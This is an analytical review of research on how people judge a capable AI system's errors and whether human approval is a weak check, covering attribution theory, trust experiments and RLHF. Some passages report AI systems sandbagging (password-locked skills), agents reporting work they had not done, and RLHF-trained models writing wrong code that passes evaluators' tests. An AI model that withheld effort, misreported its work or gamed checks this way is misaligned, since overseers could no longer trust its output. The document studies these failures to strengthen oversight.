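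Dell'Acqua and colleagues' results are less informative about whether experience protects against bad advice. Consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the brand case, but that figure combines consultants with and without GPT-4, so it shows only that experience helps with the case. All of the consultants were working in their own profession, and many still got the wrong answer by following GPT-4.

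Knowing about AI is a different kind of expertise, and there is less evidence that it protects reviewers. The consultants who received guidance on GPT-4 did no better on the brand case than those who had GPT-4 alone, and probably did worse. The guidance covered how to get good results from the AI, so it may have encouraged them to use it more without helping them judge when it was wrong. The physicians in Pakistan took a much longer course that did cover evaluation, but wrong advice still affected them. Every physician in that trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It therefore can't support the conclusion drawn from it in AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare innovation, that automation bias is a problem of neurobiology and not of education.

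People who write about AI for a living have missed its errors as well. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* gives two examples from 2026. The New York Times found invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI system had made up. Two cases don't show how often this happens, but both writers had good reason to know that language models invent quotations. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

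## How people explain a strong system's errors

A reviewer who notices an error still has to judge what caused it, a judgement psychologists call an attribution. Suppose an AI system that has drafted hundreds of sound contracts writes one with the wrong notice period. The reviewer might conclude that the system handles notice periods badly, that it made a one-off slip, or that the client's instructions were unclear. A reviewer who blames a lasting weakness will check every notice period from now on, while one who blames a slip or the instructions will probably carry on as before.

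### Attribution theory

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people find causes by comparing cases, roughly as a scientist would. His covariation model uses three comparisons. Consensus is whether others fail at the same task, consistency is whether the same person keeps failing at it, and distinctiveness is whether that person fails only at this task. If other systems get the notice period right from the same instructions and this one gets it wrong every time, the cause is probably in the system. If every system gets it wrong, the instructions are more likely to be the cause. If this system usually gets it right, the reviewer should suspect a temporary cause.

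Kelley also described the discounting principle, by which people give less weight to one possible cause when another is enough to explain what happened. If a pupil fails a mathematics exam while running a high fever, the failure is little evidence of poor mathematical ability. The principle is sound as long as the other cause, here the fever, was really present.

Causes also differ in how long they last. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, classified them by whether they are internal to the person, whether they are stable and whether anyone can control them. Aptitude is internal and stable, while a passing mood is internal and unstable. Task difficulty is external and stable, and luck is external and unstable.

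Stability matters most for what people expect next. People expect a failure to happen again if they think its cause is stable, and are less sure if they think the cause is temporary. Weiner calls this the expectancy principle and gives examples from outside the laboratory. Customers who blame a faulty product on a bad company expect more trouble and want a refund, while those who blame a bad shipment expect the next item to be fine and prefer an exchange. Weiner acknowledges that most of the individual studies allow other interpretations, but finds their agreement compelling.

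The theory may explain why people tend to attribute an unexpected failure to an unstable or outside cause. The reviewer already believes the system is capable and thinks of capability as stable. A stable weakness would contradict that belief, but a slip or a bad brief would not. Kelley's comparisons often lead to the same conclusion, because a failure after hundreds of successes looks inconsistent.

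This reasoning can fail for an uneven system, because consistency has to be judged on the same task. The earlier contracts may have had only standard notice periods. If this was the first unusual notice period, the system has no record of success with them, and a lasting weakness would explain the error as well as a slip would.

Some attribution theorists also distinguish general causes from specific ones. A pupil may fail at mathematics because of low intelligence, which would affect every subject, or low mathematical aptitude, which would not. Weiner thought the distinction reasonable but did not adopt it as a basic dimension, because no study had yet shown that ordinary people sort causes this way. If they don't, reviewers may overlook the explanation that best fits an uneven system, which is that an otherwise excellent system has a lasting weakness at one kind of task.

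### Evidence from judgements of people

In 1974, the psychologists Kay Deaux and Tim Emswiller asked students to evaluate a man or a woman who had done better than average at picking out hidden objects. When the objects were associated with men, such as tools, the students attributed a man's success more to skill and a woman's more to luck. The reverse did not happen with household objects. A London School of Economics article reports that a review of 50 years of research found the same overall pattern, with people attributing men's success largely to skill and women's typically to luck.

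This evidence is weaker than it looks. Swim and Sanna pooled the results of many such experiments in *He's skilled, she's lucky* (1996) and found that the strength of all the effects except those involving effort depended on how researchers had measured attributions. On a scale that runs from luck to skill, for example, giving more credit to skill means giving less to luck.

The psychologist Edwin Hollander argued in 1958 that group members earn "idiosyncrasy credit" by being competent and following the group's rules, and can later use it to behave in ways that others would not tolerate from a newcomer. In an experiment published in 1960, he placed a highly competent accomplice in groups of students. The groups accepted the accomplice's suggestions more readily when the accomplice had followed their rules for a while before breaking them. This is only a loose parallel to a reviewer forgiving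 a strong system, because breaking a rule is not the same as making a mistake. Hollander's credit also runs out as a person uses it, whereas a person loses no standing when others blame each failure on circumstances.

Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, used doctors' real referral decisions to study how they judged a surgeon after an operation on one of their patients. The study used a 20% sample of 2008 to 2012 insurance claims from Medicare, the American public programme that mainly covers older people. Sarsons matched male and female surgeons who had performed the same procedure on similar patients, and used the number of referrals as a measure of each doctor's opinion of the surgeon.

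| Change in the referring doctor's behaviour | Male surgeon | Female surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals after a patient died | Roughly level | Down 34% |
| Referrals after a patient unexpectedly survived | Doubled | Up 70% |
| Surgeon's quarterly Medicare billings from that doctor after a death | Down 30% | Down 60% |

Male surgeons may have received riskier patients in ways the data did not record, but Sarsons calculated that those patients would have to be 70 percentage points riskier to account for the difference. A patient's death also did not predict a surgeon's future patient deaths any better for women than for men.

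Sarsons suggests that doctors put an unexpected outcome down to ability or to chance according to a stereotype. Greater uncertainty about female surgeons can't easily explain the pattern, because a doctor who knows less about a surgeon should react more strongly to good news as well as bad, but a good outcome helped women less. A belief that women are better surgeons on average might explain it, since a death would then be more surprising and a survival less so, but Sarsons found that such a belief would not match the surgeons' measured abilities. The claims data record whom the doctors chose but not why, so the stereotype explanation remains an inference.

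The longer a doctor had been referring patients to a surgeon, the less the doctor reacted to a single outcome. Doctors also treated male and female surgeons more equally the longer they had worked with them. Some of this is reasonable, since one death adds little to a long record. But a good reputation does not cancel the effect of bad results. In *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*, McCarthy and Richards-Shubik used data on 4.5 million joint replacements and found that primary care doctors adjust their referrals in response to their own patients' outcomes.

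### Reasonable discounting and explaining away

A reviewer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a good record should soften the effect of an error. Suppose an unreliable system makes errors in 40% of cases and a reliable one in 5%, and the reviewer does not know which kind they have. Each error then multiplies the odds that the system is unreliable by 0.40 / 0.05, or 8.

A reviewer with no opinion starts at even odds, a 50% chance that the system is unreliable. If each error multiplies the odds by 8, one error raises that chance to 89%. A reviewer who has seen good work might start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One error raises that chance to 47%, and a second raises it to 88%.

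A reviewer can arrive at the 10% from the system's record, without prejudice. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, so five correct answers in a row would bring a reviewer from 50% down to 9%. Discounting errors on this basis is reasonable, and the discount shrinks quickly as errors accumulate.

Now suppose the reviewer excuses each error, for example by blaming a confusing brief without reading it. The reviewer therefore expects even a reliable system to fail in 20% of cases. An error now multiplies the odds that the system is unreliable by only 0.40 / 0.20, or 2.

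| Reviewer | Before any error | After one error | After two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 50% | 89% | 98% |
| Good opinion | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| Good opinion and an untested excuse each time | 10% | 18% | 31% |

After two errors, the reviewer who makes excuses still thinks the system is probably reliable, although the same evidence should have raised the chance that it is unreliable to 88%. This is explaining away, and the fault in it is circular. The high opinion selects the excuse, and the excuse then protects the opinion. (Statisticians also use "explaining away" for the legitimate form of discounting, in which evidence for one cause makes another less probable.)

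The reviewer has counted the good record twice, first to give the system a favourable starting point of 10% and again to reduce the weight of the errors.

The excuse of a confusing brief is also one-sided. If confusing briefs are common enough to raise a reliable system's error rate from 5% to 20%, they would also raise an unreliable system's error rate from 40% to about 49%. Two errors would then bring the probability that the system is unreliable to about 40%. A reviewer who assumes that confusing briefs affect only a reliable system gets 31%.

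Confusing briefs would also have caused errors in past work. A system that fails in 20% of cases makes about 20 errors in 100 items, whatever the cause. If 100 past items of the same kind contain only about five errors, confusing briefs can't be as common as the excuse requires.

Reading the brief would settle much of this. If it contains a mistake that would have misled any drafter, the error is not evidence about the system, and the probability stays at 10%. If the brief is clear, the error counts in full and the probability rises to 47%. Before checking, a reviewer may still give an outside cause some weight, in proportion to how often that cause has been responsible.

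The calculation treats reliability as the same across all kinds of work. If most of an uneven system's good record comes from other kinds of work, a starting point of 10% is too favourable to the system. A reviewer who starts at 30% should reach 77% after a single error, and has much less reason to look for an excuse.

### How users explain a machine's errors

In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published experiments in which people searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. Participants expected the aid to do well at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable version. The researchers told some participants why the aid might err, explaining, for example, that it looked for human-like shapes and could mistake the shading of a tree for a person. These participants trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that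 trust was unwarranted.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite this work as evidence that information about a system's limits helps people trust it appropriately. That reading is too favourable, because the explanation, though true, did not tell participants how often the aid made the mistake. Knowing that shadows cause false alarms helps a person who can check each photograph for shadows. If the person can't check, an explanation can make an error seem harmless even though the next one is just as likely.

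Users sometimes blame themselves for a system's errors. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use AI tools to identify objects and describe their surroundings. When the tool made a minor error, they often blamed their own photograph, citing problems such as poor lighting or a badly aimed camera. One described this as "garbage in, garbage out". Sakib and colleagues call this self-blame and argue that it shields the model from scrutiny.

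A bad photograph can cause a wrong description, so some of this self-blame may be correct, but Sakib and colleagues did not compare the photographs with the answers. Six interviews are also too few to show how common the habit is. The participants did have some doubts about the tool. One would double-check anything medical, and another said that invented details made her hesitant to trust it. But they could not look at the object to see whether the photograph or the model was at fault.

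Some participants tested the explanation. One took three or four pictures from different angles and believed the answer if it stayed the same. This guards against a single bad photograph, but not against a model that makes the same mistake every time. Another scanned the barcode on a can and then compared the result with the model's description. The barcode is the better test because it doesn't depend on the camera angle or the model's ability to recognise a can. Many reviewers of difficult AI work are in a similar position. They wrote the instructions and can't easily see the right answer, so they can always blame their own brief for an error.

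In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) had 162 people read conversations in which a user called Alice caught a chatbot giving the wrong time for a booking, inventing an academic reference or steering her towards careers stereotypically associated with women. Participants also rated how far chatbots are responsible for what they do, and explained their answers. About 39% described a chatbot as a program that can only follow its code, about 31% pointed to the people who build or use it, and about 30% said that a machine without consciousness can't be morally responsible. Some gave more than one of these reasons. These answers show whom people hold responsible for chatbots in general, but not what they think went wrong in a particular case.

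Participants were more willing to trust a chatbot to be right next time after the booking mistake than after the invented reference or the biased advice. Their anger and their wish to stop using it did not differ significantly among the three errors. One explanation, based on Weiner's expectancy principle, is that mixing up time zones in a booking looks like a one-off, while inventing a reference suggests a lasting tendency to make things up. But Ashktorab and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought the causes would last, so the experiment does not test this explanation.

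In one study, a chatbot apologised for its mistakes in different ways, and participants generally preferred apologies that gave a cause, although not for every kind of mistake. The correction was always the same, so giving a cause did not improve the answer. The researchers had written these apologies, but real chatbots also explain their mistakes. A reviewer should treat such an explanation as one more possibility to test, because a language model can produce a plausible but false account of an error.

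### Blame when a person and an AI system work together

When a human expert uses an AI system, people have to decide whether the expert or the system deserves credit or blame. Kim and colleagues studied this with 157 people who played students planning courses in a simulated chat with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed that one of the chosen courses was invalid. Depending on the group, the adviser found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

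Participants who saw the mistake rated the adviser less expert and less trustworthy, and were less willing to consult the adviser again. But they did not trust the AI assistant significantly more for catching it.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then repeated the design in a medical setting. Another 166 people imagined they were patients and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. In some versions, the technician lost track of the vein or produced a poor image, then corrected the problem. Across both experiments (323 participants), the expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the expert. Among participants who saw an AI system take part, the mistakes did not significantly change trust in the AI or in the human-AI team.

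Participants therefore seem to have blamed the human rather than the AI, though this is inferred from trust ratings, because neither experiment asked them directly who was responsible. Blaming the human was correct, since the human had made the mistake and the AI was right in every version. Participants had no reason to think worse of the AI, and perhaps little reason to think better of it, because its advice was correct whether it confirmed a good plan or caught a bad one.

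Participants sometimes gave the person credit for the machine's work. In the medical experiment, they rated the technician's expertise at 4.6 out of 7 when the technician worked without AI, 5.0 when the technician had to ask the AI for help, and 5.7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically. The advising experiment found no such difference.

Neither experiment covers the case that matters most to a supervisor, in which the AI makes a mistake and the human lets it through. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that in such cases the human operator tends to take the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her argument draws on accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. An experiment like Kim and colleagues', but with an AI that is sometimes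 wrong, could test her argument. A reviewer who accepts all the blame for approving a wrong answer may check more carefully next time, but may also fail to record what the error revealed about the system.

### When people lose trust instead

People don't always excuse a machine's errors. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In some, participants used details of business students' applications to predict how well the students would do, and could earn money by relying on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate, but not perfect. Participants who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

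Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In Weiner's terms, they saw human errors as unstable and the model's errors as stable. That belief is fair for a fixed statistical formula, but it does not justify choosing the less accurate forecaster. The belief fits current AI systems less well because developers replace them often, and a new version may have lost some old weaknesses and gained new ones.

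The timing and seriousness of an error also affect how people react. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people viewed a series of 14 images that an AI system had classified. They imagined they were either looking for military threats or protecting children from harmful pictures on social media. Most saw the system raise one false alarm, either serious or minor, at the beginning of the series, at the end or in between. The rest saw no errors.

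On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious errors and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. It was lowest when a serious error came at the end, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a minor error did. Individual groups differed significantly only in the military setting. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

If a system's reliability never changes, one error among 14 images is the same evidence wherever it occurs. A late error deserves more weight only if the system might be getting worse. Participants also gave their ratings right after the last image, so an error there left no time for correct answers to restore trust. The combined effect of timing and seriousness is less certain than the averages suggest, because it was no longer statistically significant when Freel and colleagues excluded the groups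 that saw no errors.

Many participants in the same experiment had the opposite reaction. They played down the error, especially in the social-media setting, by pointing to the system's overall accuracy or saying that the consequences were minor. Overall accuracy can be a sound reason to discount an error, since the system got 13 of the 14 classifications right, but it does not show whether the error came from a weakness that would cause the same mistake again.

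Together, these studies suggest when each reaction is likelier.

| | People tend to excuse the error | People tend to lose trust |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | Long and good | Short |
| Consequences | Minor | Serious, especially in high-stakes work |
| Timing | Early, with correct answers afterwards | Last thing they saw |
| Evidence of the error | Hard to obtain | Clear and immediate |
| Outside explanation | Readily available, such as a poor photograph | None at hand |
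| Kind of mistake | One that a person might make | One that looks absurd for a person |

Some rows have stronger evidence than others. The evidence for the effect of a long record comes mainly from studies of surgeons, and the idea that missing evidence encourages excuses rests largely on six interviews. The last row is based on Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with the parenting chatbot. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so it is unclear which matters most when they conflict, as when a system with an excellent record makes a serious mistake.

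The reactions can also occur in the same person. A lawyer might stop using a system for simple letters after it confuses two clients' names, but keep excusing its subtler mistakes in tax advice, where the brief is long and the answer is harder to check. The lawyer would then trust the system least where its errors are easiest to catch.

### Telling possible causes apart

A capable model's error has at least five possible causes. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and slip by chance. The instructions may have been wrong or unclear. The standard the reviewer used to judge the work may be wrong. Or the model may have the skill but not apply it fully in that setting, which researchers call withheld effort or sandbagging. Each cause has different consequences that a reviewer can check.

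| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Run exactly the same item several times in new sessions | The model fails most of the time |
| Chance slip | Run exactly the same item several times in new sessions | The model usually succeeds |
| Faulty brief | Give the same brief to a qualified person who has not seen the model's answer | The person makes the same mistake or asks for missing information |
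| Faulty answer key | Have an expert solve the item without seeing either answer | The expert agrees with the model |
| Withheld effort | Change the setting but not the task, for example by allowing more reasoning | Performance rises sharply without new information about the task |

Repeating an item is often the easiest way to check whether an error was a chance slip or a missing skill. If the model slips at random on 5% of attempts, the chance that it will fail three more times in a row is one in 8,000. If it lacks the skill and fails at that item 80% of the time, the chance is about one in two. Three more failures are strong evidence against a chance slip. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because an earlier answer can influence the next one.

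Kelly and colleagues found that strong models often fail one prompt but not its close variants. A reviewer who tested only the variants would wrongly conclude that the original failure was a slip, so the reviewer should repeat the original item too. Repeated failure can also come from a faulty brief or answer key, and the reviewer has to rule those out before concluding that the model lacks a skill.

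Reviewers can test whether a faulty brief caused an error by correcting the brief and running the item again. But a reviewer who already knows the right answer may include a hint in the new brief, and the model's success would then be weak evidence that the old brief was at fault. It is safer to have someone who has not seen the answer rewrite the brief, or to give the original brief to a qualified person.

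As AI systems improve, reviewers have more reason to doubt the answer key. When a reviewer and a model disagree about a problem at the edge of the reviewer's ability, the reviewer may be wrong. But a reviewer who assumes that the model probably knows better can count any error as a success. Only an independent solution can show whether the model is right, and a second AI model may not provide one if it shares the first model's weaknesses.

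Withheld effort is the hardest cause to identify. It need not involve intent to deceive, since a model might give short answers because training rewarded them. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied an artificial version by training models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a small number of good examples often brought the skills back without the password. Training on too few examples to teach a skill from scratch can therefore reveal that the model already had it. If the training fails, the model may lack the skill, or the training may not have brought it out.

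Reviewers won't have time to run all these checks on every mistake, but they can record an error as unexplained and count it at full weight until someone has tested the excuse. In the worked example, that would bring the reviewer with a good opinion to 88% after two errors.

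## Does this weaken human oversight of AI? The argument and its objections

Organisations often rely on human approval to make an AI system's work safe to use. A law firm may let a system draft contracts because a lawyer signs off each one, and it then treats the signature as evidence that the contract is sound. Reviewers' habits may make this evidence least reliable for the work that the system does worst. The argument has four premises:

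1. Reviewers cannot predict where a model with an uneven capability profile is weak.
2. The trust that a model earns in its strong areas spreads to its weak ones.
3. This trust makes reviewers check less and excuse the errors they notice.
4. No other check catches what reviewers miss in the weak areas.

If all four are true, human approval overstates a model's reliability most where the model is weakest.

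### A worked example

Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of its work in a strong area and 30% in a weak one. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of errors when they check carefully, but only 30% when they trust the model and relax, and that they never reject correct work. All of these figures are assumptions.

| | Errors in the work | Errors caught | Work that goes out wrong | Work approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
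| Strong area, careful checking | 2% | 80% | 0.4% | 98.4% |
| Weak area, relaxed checking | 30% | 30% | 21% | 91% |
| Weak area, careful checking | 30% | 80% | 6% | 76% |

With relaxed checking, reviewers approve 91% of the work in the weak area, although only 70% of it is right. The approval rate overstates reliability by 21 percentage points there and by 0.4 points in the strong area.

Relaxed checking accounts for 15 of the 21 points. The other 6 would get through even with careful checking, which is still 15 times the strong area's 0.4%. Approval can therefore overstate reliability most in the weak area even if trust never spreads. The second and third premises only widen the gap. To bring the weak area down to the same level, reviewers would have to catch nearly 99% of its errors.

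An average error rate can hide the problem. If a tenth of the work is in the weak area, about 2.5% of all the work goes out with errors. A manager might accept that rate, but 85% of the errors are in that tenth.

The 30% catch rate is the most important assumption. It falls within the 20% to 46% range that Dratsch and colleagues found for radiologists shown wrong suggestions, although earned trust may explain only part of that result.

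### Are capability profiles smoothing out?

The first premise would matter less if models were losing their weak areas, and there is some evidence that they are. GPT-6.2 Astra is far more consistent on elementary prompts than models released a few months earlier, and the jaggedness index fell from one Gemini model to the next in Morris and colleagues' small example. If the error rate in the weak area dropped from 30% to 3%, only 2.1% of the work would go out with errors, even with relaxed checking.

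But progress on questions with a definite answer may not carry over to other work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. It cites an experiment from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents were given the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. But the researchers who had written the two papers graded the results and firmly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

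Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar gap in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

These experiments cover only three research questions in total, and a single round of tests can't show that a gap is growing. But the experiments suggest that more even results on elementary prompts are a poor predictor of performance on open-ended work.

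They also count slightly against the first premise. A supervisor who knows that models are weaker at open-ended work can predict roughly where errors will be. But the supervisor will find it harder to predict which part of a given piece of work is bad, because the same paper can contain competent code and a conclusion that the data do not support. So the premise is more plausible for individual pieces of work than for broad kinds of task.

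### Does trust spread, and does it reduce checking?

People often do not generalise at all, as Vafa and colleagues found for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. Biswas and colleagues also measured a modest carry-over, with a main estimate of about 0.3 points for each point of belief. At that rate, a reviewer who thought the model was 98% accurate in one area would start a task in the next area about 8 points more trusting than a reviewer who had thought it was 70% accurate. That difference alone would be unlikely to cut the catch rate from 80% to 30%.

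The second premise is more convincing if reviewers rely on a model's general reputation as well as their own experience. A reviewer who has never seen a model do tax work may still have heard that it solves research problems in mathematics. Trust can also spread more easily between tasks that seem to need the same ability. But there is little direct evidence for large effects, and this premise is probably the weakest of the first three.

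The usual objection to the third premise is that some people judge a machine's errors harshly, as research on algorithm aversion shows. But they can judge only the errors they notice, so their harshness may protect people mainly from errors that are easy to see.

### The confirmation bias study

A stronger test of the third premise is whether reviewers find errors when paid to look for them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Confirmation Bias*, as part of research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to help people judge AI systems more capable than themselves. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

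Recchia and colleagues first re-examined an encouraging result from 2022. Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, and thought that questioning the model closely had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues analysed 399 of these attempts at factual questions, they found that people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages than those who didn't (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Many of them may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

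A person who copies the model only when they don't know the answer can score higher than either would alone, without any skill at judging the model's work. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers and would score 47.5% alone by guessing the rest from four options. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. The strategy then scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the strategy does no better than copying every answer.

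In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but stayed below the 75% that the model scored when asked directly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the study, gives the full results.

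Half of the participants also read arguments the model wrote for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. But they did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues found this by exploring the data afterwards.

The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants

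- estimated the probability that each of the two answers was right
- read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"
- gave a new estimate
- spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI
- gave a final estimate.

One group followed only these steps. The other also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

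| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |

Neither group beat a policy of accepting every answer. GPT-4's suggested research questions did not help, perhaps because many were poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

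Scores varied much more among the people who worked without AI. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but the group without AI had only ten people and was not part of the randomised comparison, so its results can't establish this.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they did their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues plot this rise but do not state its size. Confidence also rose in a second wave of 39 participants, who received a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", because AI was usually right. This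 participant relied on the system's general record to settle a question they could not judge, much as the second premise predicts.

The research had some value, since participants' odds on GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

A reviewer who searches an answer for errors and finds none has some reason to be more confident in it. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose a wrong answer one time in five. A search that finds nothing should raise the reviewer's confidence to 79%. But average confidence in wrong answers should still fall to about 63% (0.8 × 79%), because one search in five exposes the error and reduces confidence to zero. If that average rises instead, reviewers are probably reading too much into searches that found nothing, or treating support for one detail as support for the conclusion.

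There is another possible explanation. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and the online material that misled participants may also have misled it during training. If so, even an unbiased researcher might have become more confident in some of the wrong answers.

The experiment also can't show how much the system's reputation mattered, because every participant received the same description of it. GPT-4 is an old model, and the participants were not experts. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better methods of oversight. Still, their results show that telling people to verify an answer, and paying them to do it, may not be enough for them to find the errors in it.

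They also warn that knowing what a model is likely to claim can bias a reviewer before they read anything. Someone deciding whether a powerful model is safe may start out believing that it is, because the model is so competent at everything else.

### Checks that do not depend on trust

Some checks don't depend on a model's reputation. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. Software tests work similarly. If such a check caught 90% of the errors that relaxed reviewers missed in the worked example, the share of work released with errors would fall from 21% to 2.1%. The fourth premise is therefore false for much of mathematics and for many programming tasks.

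These checks still depend on people to specify the right thing. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem answers the question a company needed answered. A program can pass every test and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to test.

AI systems can also check work that has no single right answer. *Into the Unknown* (Kim, Welleck and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. None of the 135 results met all the conditions scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its records. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), GPT-6 Astra graded the results. It examined each paper four times, along with the agent's files, and had to cite evidence for its verdicts.

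A person who read only the finished papers could easily have missed such faults. But the failure rate needs careful interpretation, because a paper failed the integrity check if it broke any one of the rules that counted, and the AI judge may also have made mistakes.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had access to AI reviews of their papers. Over dozens of rounds of revision, an agent's own review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews identified many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. A human supervisor who read those reviews would have had plenty of warning.

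*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports a larger trial in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed 936 studies. The agents checked results reliably when they could run the code behind them. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them.

These checks work best when there is a record to compare with a claim. They are much less useful for deciding whether a question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it, or when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues list such decisions among those that agents can't improve just by trying to raise a score. Legal strategy and literary interpretation raise similar problems, because a checker can confirm a citation without showing that the argument that relies on it is good.

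Kapoor and colleagues' distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks concerns how well AI performs, not how well people can check it. But the two are closely connected because developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a program can mark, so the model is more likely to do badly on work that has no automatic check. The fourth premise therefore holds most often where the model is weak, even though it fails for much AI work.

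Human experts can sometimes fill this gap. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the researchers who graded the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they clearly recognised the poor work. They also knew that AI had written it, which may have made them stricter. Few reviewers know the exact problem that well or have that much time to spend on it.

### When the same judgements train the model

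Reviewers' mistakes have a further effect when developers use human judgements to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the most common version, the predicted chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B is

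1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Training then makes the language model more likely to write answers with high scores. If raters mistake an assertive tone for accuracy, the reward model learns to reward assertiveness.

Early evidence suggested that this happens. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that an answer's assertiveness affected how many factual errors raters thought it contained. They also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback made models more assertive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, showed that the problem went beyond tone. After training, a model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed all the tests its evaluators had designed. These programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

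*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. In a test of selling products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias can grow during training. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief, but its basic result applies to any trait, including an assertive style. Training increases a trait if answers that have it tend to earn higher rewards than the model's other answers.

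Suppose that a model gives a confident wrong answer 20% of the time and a cautious correct one 80% of the time. Raters prefer the confident wrong answer in 60% of comparisons. If all answers of the same kind earn the same reward, training changes the odds of a confident wrong answer to

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^β

where β measures how hard training pushes for reward. The old odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. With β at 1, the share of confident wrong answers rises from 20% to 27%. With β at 5, it rises to about 65%.

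The effect is smaller when the model already strongly favors the right answer. If 1% of its answers are confident and wrong at the start, the same training with β at 5 raises that share to 7%. Biased ratings therefore do the most damage where the model is split between right and wrong answers, which is probably more common in its weak areas.

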